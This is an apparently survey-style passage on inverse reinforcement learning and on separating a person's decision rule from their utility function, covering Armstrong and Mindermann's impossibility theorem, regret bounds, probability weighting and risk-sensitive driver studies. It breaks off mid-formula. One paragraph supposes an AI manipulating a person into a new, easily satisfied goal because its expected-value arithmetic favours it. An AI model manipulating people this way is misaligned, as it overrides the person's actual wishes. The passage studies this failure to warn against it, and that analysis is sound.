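So far the learner has known the person's decision rule, but usually it has to infer the rule as well as the utility function. A person might take option B because their decision rule guards against the worst case, or because their utility function gives little extra value to the best outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can settle which explanation is right, even for a learner that can predict everything the person would do.

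### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which maps reward functions to policies. The planner includes the person's decision rule and everything else that affects how values lead to actions, such as false beliefs, habits and lapses of attention. The learner observes only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ that produces it.

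They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The planner can ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, so someone who takes B could have any utilities.

Observing a person in new environments can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping and next-state redistribution, but it may not separate the decision rule from the utility function, because a planner can ignore the reward in the new environments too. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records of a person, but the best action differs between them. Any method that uses only the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds.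 Its probabilities of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however long the records are.

### Degenerate explanations

Suppose that each morning a woman takes her umbrella if rain is forecast, but leaves it at home if the forecast is dry or she is late. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry, slightly dislikes carrying an umbrella, and forgets it when she is in a hurry. Several other pairs of utility function and decision rule predict her behaviour just as well.

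| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What an AI maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Plans sensibly but forgets when late | Staying dry is good, carrying is slightly bad | Remind her on wet mornings when she is late |
| Indifferent | Outputs her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | Make sure she still forgets the umbrella when late |
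| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | Get her to do the opposite every morning |
| Intended, reversed | Plans sensibly to get as little reward as possible, but forgets when late | Staying dry is bad, carrying is slightly good | Hide the umbrella on wet days and press it on her on dry ones |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour as the original because its two sign changes cancel. If $-p$ is the planner that applies $p$ to the negative of any reward function it is given, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$.

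All five pairs predict her behaviour equally well and differ only in what an AI using them would do for her. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes this distinction in reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we attribute beliefs and desires to people in order to predict them. An AI that wants to satisfy someone's preferences attributes them in order to decide what to do for that person.

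### Why simplicity doesn't help

When too many explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual response is to prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Their argument starts from any pair that fits the behaviour, including the simplest. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy, and a program needs only a few more instructions to do this. A few more again turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero. So for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

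$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner and $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The same goes for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction, and repeating it restores the original, so a pair and its reverse differ in complexity by at most $c$.

How small $c$ is depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can express basic operations such as negating a function or finding the action with the highest reward. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

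| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every behaviour under some planner | Theorem |
| The three degenerate pairs fit the behaviour | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are within $c$ of the simplest pair that fits | Theorem, given a reasonable language |
| A pair and its reverse are within $c$ of each other | Theorem, given a reasonable language |
| Any pair that people would find reasonable is well above the minimum | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

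The conjecture is the weakest step. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a reasonable pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include such details and also settle what counts as a bias, which cultures disagree about and individuals change their minds about. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the rest has to come from somewhere else.

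These points show that the intended pair of decision rule and utility function is complicated, but the person's behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might well work by representing what she wants and how she plans. Like any program, it would contain details that her behaviour doesn't show, but it would be no longer than its rivals. The intended pair could then be the simplest of all, and the theorems don't rule this out.

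The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. Suppose an AI gives probability $q$ to the true reward function $R$ and $1-q$ to $-R$. The expected value of any policy is then

$$q\,V_R + (1-q)(-V_R) = (2q-1)\,V_R$$

where $V_R$ is the policy's average return under $R$. If $q$ is above one half, the AI acts exactly as if it were certain of the truth, and if $q$ is below one half, it does as much harm as it can. With a simplicity prior, $q$ depends on which pair has the slightly shorter program. A language with a built-in command for maximising might favour the true pair, and one with a built-in command for minimising might favour its reverse. Observation never changes $q$, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where a choice between two theories that always make the same predictions has no practical consequences.

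Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others could still meet this requirement.

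Some researchers use Occam's razor to argue against dividing people into a planner and a reward. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people complete patterns learned from their society, and that acting rationally is one of the norms they learn. The theory needs neither a built-in mechanism for maximising utility nor a separate utility function for each context, which the paper counts as an advantage. Even if the theory predicts people's behaviour well, it doesn't give an AI a fixed reward function to maximise for them.

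### How badly a best guess can go

An AI might accept that it cannot identify the reward function and look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which limits how well this can work. Regret here has its reinforcement-learning sense of lost average return. If any reward function with values between −1 and 1 could be the true one, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

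$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi,R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',R} \text{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

In other words, the worst case for any policy is at least half as bad as the worst that any policy could do.

The proof again pairs each reward function with its negative. If returns range from −10 to 10 under the reward function where they vary most, the largest possible regret is 20. A policy that earns 10 under this reward function has no regret if the function is the true one, but a regret of 20 if its negative is. A policy that earns 0 has a regret of 10 either way. For every policy, the two regrets add up to 20, so the larger is at least 10.

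Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that receives maximum reward in the shower, perhaps because the water has short-circuited its sensor. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes, but it can't rule out that the reward for baking is the false one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result about the share of attainable value an agent loses. If only one of two states is valuable and the agent doesn't know which, its best worst-case strategy is to alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

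An AI that acts on its best guess gives up even the protection of hedging. It earns 10 if the guess is right and risks the full regret of 20 if it is wrong. The theorem doesn't give the probability of a wrong guess, and a good guess may have no regret at all. But the AI can't learn that probability from behaviour alone, so any confidence in the guess has to come from the AI's assumptions.

Averaging over several guesses can also be dangerous, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe in an appendix. Suppose an AI can manipulate a person into behaving differently. It assigns a 95% probability to the person's real preferences staying the same, and 5% to the person coming to really want whatever they were manipulated into pursuing. Without manipulation, the person gets a value of 5. The AI finds a new goal that is very easy to satisfy. Manipulating the person into pursuing it gives them a value of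 10 if they come to really want it and 4.9 if they don't. The expected value of manipulation is then $0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 4.9 \approx 5.16$, which is more than 5, so the AI manipulates the person.

### Assumptions about how people plan

People constantly infer what others want, and often agree about it, even though the theorems apply to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

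Some normative assumptions are hard to doubt. One is that people usually do better for themselves than they would by acting at random. This rules out the reversed umbrella pair but not the greedy pair, under which she always does perfectly. A designer could ban the three degenerate pairs by name, but near copies would remain, such as a pair whose planner ignores the reward on every day except Tuesday.

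A designer can instead restrict the planner to a short list of decision rules and find which fits best. How much the learner can infer depends on the restriction. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the learner assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best behaviour eventually vanishes, it can generally discover only the preferred action in each state. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can also bound its error about the reward function, with a bound that depends on how often the person visits each state. But real people don't know the exact value of every action, as perfect Boltzmann rationality requires.

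Even a narrow family of planners may leave the reward wide open. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examines the comparisons that companies use to train language models, in which a person sees two responses and picks the better one. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one response is

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward, $\beta$ is how much attention the person pays to it, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for longer answers. If 73% of people choose response X over response Y, then $\ell$ is about 1. The reward gap could be 1 with full attention ($\beta = 1$), or 10 with a tenth of the attention. Or Y could be better by 1, with a default of 2 in favour of X. Xing proves that suitable defaults make any set of rewards fit any set of comparisons. If the learner assumes that there are no defaults, the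 comparisons reveal which response in each pair is better, but still not by how much.

Prior knowledge about the person also helps. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the AI already knows that he hates anchovies, it should suspect a mistake. De Font-Reaulx also proposes inferring values from other values: someone who gets a flu vaccination probably values being vaccinated, and so probably values not having flu. Both inferences are sensible, but they assume that people pursue their ends fairly competently, and the AI must first have learned somehow that Ben hates anchovies.

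### What people say, endorse and call a mistake

The AI could ask the woman whether she meant to leave her umbrella behind. Her answer is also behaviour, so Theorem 1 applies to it, because some planner would make her give that answer whatever she wanted. The answer is evidence about her values only if the AI assumes that she usually means what she says, which is a much weaker assumption than that she maximises expected utility.

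Economists have used this approach to separate mistakes from preferences. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people an incentive to report truthfully which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the axiom. Behaviour alone would not have shown that they regarded the original choices as mistakes. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that studies of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching", so people may partly be reporting what the experimenter has just taught them. Other people may stand by choices that break the axioms, and an AI should then treat those choices as intentional.

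People are not always good at describing how they choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then make 13 similar choices. An agent given only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The gap was larger for people whose choices departed more often from expected utility, whose decision rule an AI would most need to learn. When a language model wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the choices, so people seem to have difficulty putting their preferences into words. However, the experiment measured success by what people later chose, so instructions that described how a person wished to choose, rather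 than how they usually did, would have counted as inaccurate.

Response times and eye movements may also help. Xing suggests using them to distinguish a person who finds two options equally good from one who has not noticed how they differ.

Evidence from inside the decision-maker could in principle reveal more than behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want to win and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in either case, even though the rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when her chances were good or when they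 were bad. But they would have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented that chance, and the corresponding parts of a human brain have no such labels.

### Learning the planner where the reward is known

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, propose learning the planner from data. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An AI that knew how the student planned could tell that they had misjudged the time and had not wanted to miss the deadline.

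The method first needs tasks with a known reward function and known human behaviour. The learner uses these to train a neural network to predict behaviour from reward, so that the network imitates the person's planner, including its biases. For tasks with unknown rewards, the learner keeps the network fixed and adjusts its reward estimate until the predicted behaviour matches the person's.

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this approach because it makes two additional assumptions. The first is that the person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks, which excludes planners that behave arbitrarily in each new environment. This isn't enough alone, because someone who always minimises the negative of their reward also plans consistently. The second is that some rewards are known, which excludes that possibility by showing whether the person tends to seek reward or avoid it. Shah and colleagues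 also consider assuming that the person is close to optimal instead of using known rewards. Their results were mixed, partly because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The behaviour need not resemble good performance. In a simulated task of picking up an object and placing it at a goal, the network inferred useful rewards from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on those rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method does as well as the observed behaviour allows. The proof requires new behaviour to come from the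 same distribution as the training examples.

To work on people, both methods need tasks in which someone knows the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues took their rewards from a simulator and call estimating rewards from other signals an open problem. An experimenter can pay people for points in a game, but a participant may also want to finish early or avoid looking foolish, and the learner would then mistake those wishes for biases. This approach also assumes that a rule learned in the game carries over to the decisions the AI will help with. Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task, so someone who averages over the possible outcomes of small wagers may still guard against the worst case when choosing a medical treatment.

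## Which choices tell one decision rule from another?

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result depends on letting the planner be any function. A learner that considers only a few candidate rules can often tell them apart, but only if it sees the right choices. Some of the most natural questions to ask a person don't reveal which rule they use.

### Two people whom simple gambles cannot separate

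Paula and Umar both dislike risk, but for different reasons. Paula's utility is proportional to money. When she judges a gamble, she starts from its worse outcome $y$ and adds the improvement that the better outcome $x$ would bring, weighted by the square of its probability $p$:

$$y + p^2(x - y)$$

This is an instance of risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as rational. Umar maximises expected utility, and his utility is the square root of the money he receives.

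Suppose someone offers Paula and Umar $x$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Paula values this at $p^2x$. Umar's expected utility is $p\sqrt{x}$, which is also his utility from receiving $p^2x$ for certain. A 50% chance of 100 is therefore worth 25 to both of them, and they agree on the price of every other gamble of this form. A learner could not distinguish them even from their answers to thousands of such questions.

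An even gamble between 100 and 36 does separate them. Paula values it at $36 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 64 = 52$. Umar's expected utility is the average of 10 and 6, which is 8, the utility he gets from 64, so he values the gamble at 64. The gamble amounts to a certain 36 plus an even chance of another 64. Each of them would pay 16 for that chance alone. Paula adds that 16 to the 36, but Umar values the gamble more highly because the same risk matters less to him when he is sure of having 36.

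In general, Umar's price exceeds Paula's by

$$2p(1-p)\sqrt{y}\left(\sqrt{x}-\sqrt{y}\right)$$

This is zero when the worse outcome, $y$, is nothing. It is largest when the odds are even and $y$ is a quarter of the top prize, $x$. If the top prize is 100, the most revealing gamble is therefore an even chance of 100 or 25.

The difference matters to an AI that acts for Paula. If it has watched her take only simple gambles and assumes that she maximises expected utility, it will infer that she has Umar's utility function. Offered a choice between 58 for certain and the gamble between 100 and 36, it will take the gamble, although Paula would prefer the 58.

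### Known odds

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test for probability weighting. People first choose between \$1 million for certain and a gamble that pays \$5 million with probability 10%, \$1 million with probability 89%, and nothing with probability 1%. They then choose between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second.

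No utility function can explain both choices under expected utility. If the certain million is better than the gamble, subtracting $0.89\,u(1\text{m})$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

which also implies that an 11% chance of \$1 million is better than a 10% chance of \$5 million. Someone who weights probabilities can make both choices without contradiction. With Paula's squared weights, going from 100% to 99% costs 0.0199 of weight, while going from 11% to 10% costs only 0.0021.

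Ellis and Huang included questions like these in their lottery experiment. With prizes of 10 and 20, one of their sets would distinguish Paula from Umar as follows.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Paula takes | Umar takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 80% chance of 20 | Riskier | Riskier |
| 25% chance of 10 | 20% chance of 20 | Riskier | Riskier |
| 10 for certain | 20% chance of 20, 75% chance of 10 | Safer | Riskier |

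The chances in the second row are a quarter of those in the first. Comparing these two rows is a standard test of expected utility, but Paula passes it, because squaring divides both of her weights by sixteen and leaves their ratio unchanged. Only the last row shows that she weights probabilities. She values the riskier option there at about 9.4, because she gives the 5% chance of getting nothing more than 5% of the weight. A learner can therefore fail to detect that a person weights probabilities if it picks the wrong version of the test.

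Three-quarters of the participants reversed their preferences at least once in a way that violates expected utility. Some of these reversals may have been lapses, since a person who finds two lotteries about equally good may pick either. Ellis and Huang fitted an expected-utility model with random errors to each person's 13 choices, and it correctly predicted 75% of their later choices. Cumulative prospect theory, the best-known model with probability weighting, did about as well. So a handful of choices can show that someone doesn't quite follow expected utility, even when a richer rule is no better at predicting what they will do.

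Choices that violate expected utility also don't establish that a person weights probabilities. Regret theory, in which people anticipate how they will feel about the option they gave up, accounts for Allais's pattern too.

### Unknown odds

Paula squares every probability, whatever its source, so she has no reason to prefer either of Ellsberg's urns if she thinks red and black are equally likely in both. Ellsberg's test therefore detects a reluctance to rely on a single estimate rather than a rule like Paula's.

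The usual choices don't show how strong that reluctance is. A person who thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn lies between 30% and 70% will prefer the known urn for either colour. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), explains the same preferences with a range from 0% to 100%, which makes the unknown urn worth nothing in the worst case.

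The learner can measure the range by making the known urn less attractive until the person is indifferent between the urns. Someone with the range of 30% to 70% becomes indifferent when the known urn holds 30 winning balls out of 100, whether the prize is for red or black. Someone with a single estimate of 50% becomes indifferent at 50 winning balls, and someone who considers every share possible prefers the known urn until it has no winning balls left. If the indifference points are shares $m_r$ for red and $m_b$ for black, the person's range for red runs from $m_r$ to $1 - m_b$. Every bet has the same two prizes, so the curvature of the person's utility function cannot distort the measurement.

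### Changed menus

A person who follows minimax regret chooses C from A, B and C, but chooses A once B is removed. None of the other three rules allows this switch unless A and C are exactly tied. Removing an option changes the regrets only if that option was the best available in some state. If the learner removes an option that was never best and the person doesn't switch, the learner still can't tell whether the person follows minimax regret.

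Other habits can produce the same switch. C lies between A and B in both states, so someone who likes a compromise might choose it from the full menu but have no special reason to choose it when only A and C remain. The person may also have overlooked something.

Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, give a condition that can rule out one kind of oversight as an explanation for someone's choices. They model an AI adviser that may misread a menu and then recommends the best of what it believes is there. They require only that whatever it sees on a menu, it also sees on any longer menu that includes the first. The same mathematics applies to a human chooser. Suppose a woman takes C when it is the only option, so she must see it. She must still see C when A is added, so if she then takes A, she prefers A to C. When B is added as well, she must still see both A and C, yet now she takes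 C. No single ranking fits these choices, so this kind of misreading cannot explain them. But people may notice less as menus grow, and a woman who overlooked A in the list of three would make the same choices as someone who minimises regret.

A choice between two gambles on a die avoids both problems.

| Die shows | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Gamble Y | 21 | 31 | 11 |

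Y offers the same prizes as X in a different order, with 1 added to each. Anyone who considers only the prizes and their odds takes Y, including Paula, Umar and a follower of maximin. A follower of minimax regret compares the gambles for each result of the die. If utility is roughly proportional to money over this range, this person takes X, because X falls short of Y by at most 11, while Y falls short of X by 19 when the die shows 5 or 6. With only two gambles on offer, the choice of X can't come from overlooking a third option or favouring a compromise.

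### Inferring a driver's range of probabilities

A learner that watches someone drive can't usually put carefully designed gambles to them. Singh and colleagues instead restrict the candidate rules to a broad family and look for the member that best fits the driving. The family consists of coherent risk measures. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a single number $\rho(Z)$, and it is coherent if it meets four conditions:

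- A plan that never costs more than another never counts as riskier.
- Adding a fixed amount to every possible cost adds that amount to the risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

The average cost and the worst possible cost both qualify. So do many measures in between, such as the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, which is known as conditional value at risk. A theorem from mathematical finance shows what they have in common. A risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the highest average cost over some closed, convex set $P$ of probability distributions:

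$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in P} \sum_i q(i)\,Z(i)$$

This is maxmin expected utility applied to costs, so the learner can infer $P$ instead of picking a rule from a list. $P$ shows where the driver falls between simple averaging and considering only the worst case.

Paula fits this family. Her price of 52 for the even gamble between 100 and 36 equals the lowest average payoff when the chance of the better outcome can be anywhere from one quarter to three quarters. Umar doesn't fit unless the learner first converts his money into utilities, because adding a guaranteed 36 to a gamble raises his price by more than 36.

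The learner infers by elimination which distributions the driver considers possible. Suppose the car ahead either brakes or keeps going, and the driver chooses a gap $g$ between 0 and 1. The driver's loss is $10(1-g)^2$ if the car brakes and $g^2$ if it keeps going. The gap $g = 5/7$ has the lowest average loss when the probability of braking is 0.2. Braking causes the larger loss at that gap, 0.82 against 0.51, so a driver who considered a higher probability possible would have left more room. If the driver chooses $g = 5/7$, the learner can therefore discard every distribution that puts braking above 0.2. It learns nothing about the lower end of the driver's range, because only the upper end affected the choice.

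With more than two possible events, each observed choice rules out part of the space of distributions in the same way. In a simulation with three events, about 20 observations brought the learned set close to the true one. Singh and colleagues also prove that the learned set predicts the same actions as the true set, given suitably curved costs and enough optimal choices from across the range of situations. Both results assume that the learner knows the cost function.

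Many observations are redundant because they rule out only possibilities that earlier ones already ruled out. Chen and colleagues let the robot choose its own manoeuvres to test possibilities it has not yet explored. In one simulation, this ruled out a set of possibilities at the eighth step that random manoeuvres had still left untouched at the 47th. On a road, though, a car that brakes to find out how nervous the driver behind it is would be a hazard.

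If the learner doesn't know the cost function either, a choice constrains only the products of probabilities and cost weights. Doubling the cost of a crash has much the same effect on a driver as doubling its probability. Singh and colleagues separate the two by assuming that the cost is a weighted sum of known features. The weights add up to 1 and so do the probabilities, so summing the products over events gives the weights, and summing them over features gives the probabilities. The result is approximate because the method doesn't force the products to come from one set of weights and probabilities. The method also depends on the list of features. If the cost of a near miss could have any shape, a steeper cost could always explain the same choices as a more pessimistic range of probabilities.

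### What ten drivers revealed

In the driving study, ten people followed a simulated car that picked one of four manoeuvres at random every 1.5 seconds. Singh and colleagues fitted two models to one minute of each person's driving and tested them on another minute. Both models allowed for random errors and used the same six cost features. One assumed that the driver averaged over the true probabilities, while the other inferred a set of distributions.

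The model with a set of distributions predicted the distance between the cars better than the simpler model for every driver. Its error was 2.6% to 22.0% lower, with an average reduction of about 11%. The largest gain was for a highly risk-averse driver who stayed about six car lengths back and behaved as if the car ahead would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, although the true figure was 0.3. The smallest gain was for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and whose inferred set showed no particular bias or spread. The simpler model occasionally did better for the risk-averse driver, but only when the cars were five or six lengths apart and little was at stake. When the cars were close, the model with a set of distributions correctly assigned a probability of about 0.89 to the driver braking.

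For this driver, the two models inferred very similar cost weights but made very different predictions, so adjusting the weights could not have had the same effect as allowing for caution. For another cautious driver, the inferred weights differed. The model that allowed for caution put a weight of 0.64 on not falling far behind, while the simpler model put 0.23 on it and more than doubled the other model's weight on not getting too close. The simpler model represented the driver's caution as a difference in what the driver wanted.

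The range of 0.5 to 0.85 doesn't include the true probability of 0.3. This driver may have been guarding against the worst, or may have thought that the car braked more often than it did. Singh and colleagues didn't tell participants the probabilities, so the driving is consistent with either explanation. This matters for transfer because a driver with a mistaken belief would presumably welcome an AI that corrected it and closed the gap, while a cautious driver might not. Telling the drivers the true odds and watching whether they moved closer would help to settle which explanation is right.

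### Reward already earned

Adding a fixed amount to every possible cost raises a coherent risk measure by the same amount. A person who applies such a measure to future costs should therefore ignore what they have already won or lost, however cautious they are about probabilities. So should anyone who maximises average reward. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the observation that people often take past wins and losses into account.

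In their example, a person chooses between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Someone who has earned nothing may take the €50, while someone with €1,000 in hand may gamble. At even odds, Umar would make both of these choices. With nothing in hand, he gets a utility of 7.07 from the certain option and 6.12 from the gamble. With €1,000, he gets 32.40 from the certain option and 32.77 from the gamble. Paula values the gamble at €37.50 in both cases and always takes the €50, so the choice made with €1,000 in hand also distinguishes her from Umar.

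Lazzati and Metelli model a person who has a reward function $r$ for the task and a separate utility function $U$ for the total reward, and who chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[U\!\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\right)\right]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. If $U$ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected reward. If it flattens out, as Umar's does, the person avoids risk. The best action can then depend on the reward so far, which the standard behavioural models of IRL cannot represent unless that running total is part of the state.

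To see whether people behave this way, they asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards, in different situations and with different amounts already earned. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount already earned. This is suggestive evidence against any rule that depends only on future rewards. But the sample was small, and people asked about one situation at several levels of earnings may feel that their answers should vary. The other five may still have cared about risk, because some curved utility functions, such as the exponential, imply the same caution at every level of wealth.

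Lazzati and Metelli take the reward function as known and try to learn only $U$. They call this utility learning, and describe learning both functions at once as more interesting and harder. Even the easier problem has no unique solution in a single environment. If someone chooses a certain €50 over an even chance of €150 or nothing, the learner can infer only that €50 is worth at least half as much to them as €150, taking €0 to be worth 0. It could be worth 55% as much, or 90%.

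Propositions 4.1 to 4.4 in their paper each describe a way in which this can cause trouble:

- **New transition probabilities (Proposition 4.1).** Two utility functions can fit the same behaviour and yet have no optimal policy in common once the probabilities change. If the chance of €150 rises from 50% to 65%, the person with the 55% figure should gamble and the person with the 90% figure should not.
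- **New rewards (Proposition 4.2).** The same can happen if the probabilities stay as they were but the rewards change.
- **Imitation (Proposition 4.3).** Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal for one of the fitting utility functions can be much worse for another. If €50 is worth exactly half as much as €150, the even gamble is as good as the certain €50, and an AI with that utility function might take it on behalf of someone who would hate to.
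- **Evaluation (Proposition 4.4).** Two fitting utility functions can also disagree widely about how good a given policy is.

By Proposition 4.5, the learner can identify $U$ exactly if it sees all the person's optimal deterministic policies under every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards, and if there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. The person must also have the same attitude to risk in all these environments. No one could collect all those policies, but the result confirms that the ambiguity comes from too little variety in the environments, not from the model itself.

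### Why clear-cut decisions reveal little

Lazzati and Metelli prove that $U$ has no effect on behaviour when each action has only one possible result, because a person then takes the path with the highest total reward. A learner can therefore infer someone's attitude to risk only from choices with uncertain results.

Choices made under uncertainty can also reveal what people value. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the loss from treating a patient who is not having one, and $1-c$ the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, the expected loss is $c(1-q)$ from treating and $(1-c)q$ from not treating. A doctor who minimises expected loss therefore treats when $q \ge c$.

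If every case is clear, with $q$ equal to 0 or 1, all doctors make the same decisions, and $c$ could be anything between 0 and 1. The learner can only infer $c$ from uncertain cases. For example, a doctor who treats patients at a risk of 21% but not at 19% must have a $c$ of about 0.2, and so regards a missed heart attack as about four times as bad as needless treatment. The number of decisions the learner needs is inversely proportional to the error it will tolerate in $c$ and to how often cases near the threshold come up. Laidlaw and Russell also show that the learner can sometimes recover $c$ from a doctor who makes systematic mistakes, for example by ignoring part of the patient's record.

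These results still depend on the assumption that the doctor minimises expected cost, and the same threshold implies different values under another rule. Suppose a doctor believes that the true risk could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, and chooses the option whose worst expected cost is lower. If this doctor also starts treating at an estimate of 20%, the worst expected cost of treating is $0.9c$ and that of not treating is $0.4(1-c)$. These are equal when a missed heart attack is 2.25 times as bad as needless treatment, rather than the four times implied by minimising expected cost. A learner therefore cannot infer both the doctor's values and the doctor's caution from one threshold. To separate them, the learner could compare decisions based on vague estimates with decisions based on well-established ones, much as Ellsberg compared his urns.

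A similar trade-off arises when rewards vary. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) infer a distribution of rewards for each action instead of a single number. In one test, a simulated agent could go to either of two goals on a grid, one with a reliable reward and one with a highly variable reward. The agent was risk averse and chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. Bayesian IRL, an older method that infers a reward distribution but matches only average returns, got the average rewards roughly right. However, it gave falsely high estimates in one corner of the grid and missed the variability. The new method correctly inferred that both goals were valuable and that one had a variable reward.

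Wu and colleagues helped their method by building in the assumption that the demonstrator was risk-averse. Part of the method is neutral between decision rules. It looks for rewards under which the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given total, which anyone who prefers more reward would count as an advantage. But to work out how an agent would act on those rewards, the method needs a particular risk measure, and in most of the experiments this was the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. The results held up under other measures that were not too far from the demonstrator's own attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues leave learning that attitude from the demonstrations to future work. Their method therefore learns about rewards by assuming the decision rule, the reverse of utility learning, which assumes the rewards.

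### AI agents that learn from a person's choices

Language models now make this kind of inference without an explicit behavioural model. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, test whether they can separate two sources of caution. In the 2026 version of the study, simulated people divide a budget between two assets, each of which pays out in one of two equally likely states. Their preferences follow a model by the economist Faruk Gul:

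$$\frac{1}{2+\beta}\,u(x_{\max}) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{2+\beta}\right)u(x_{\min})$$

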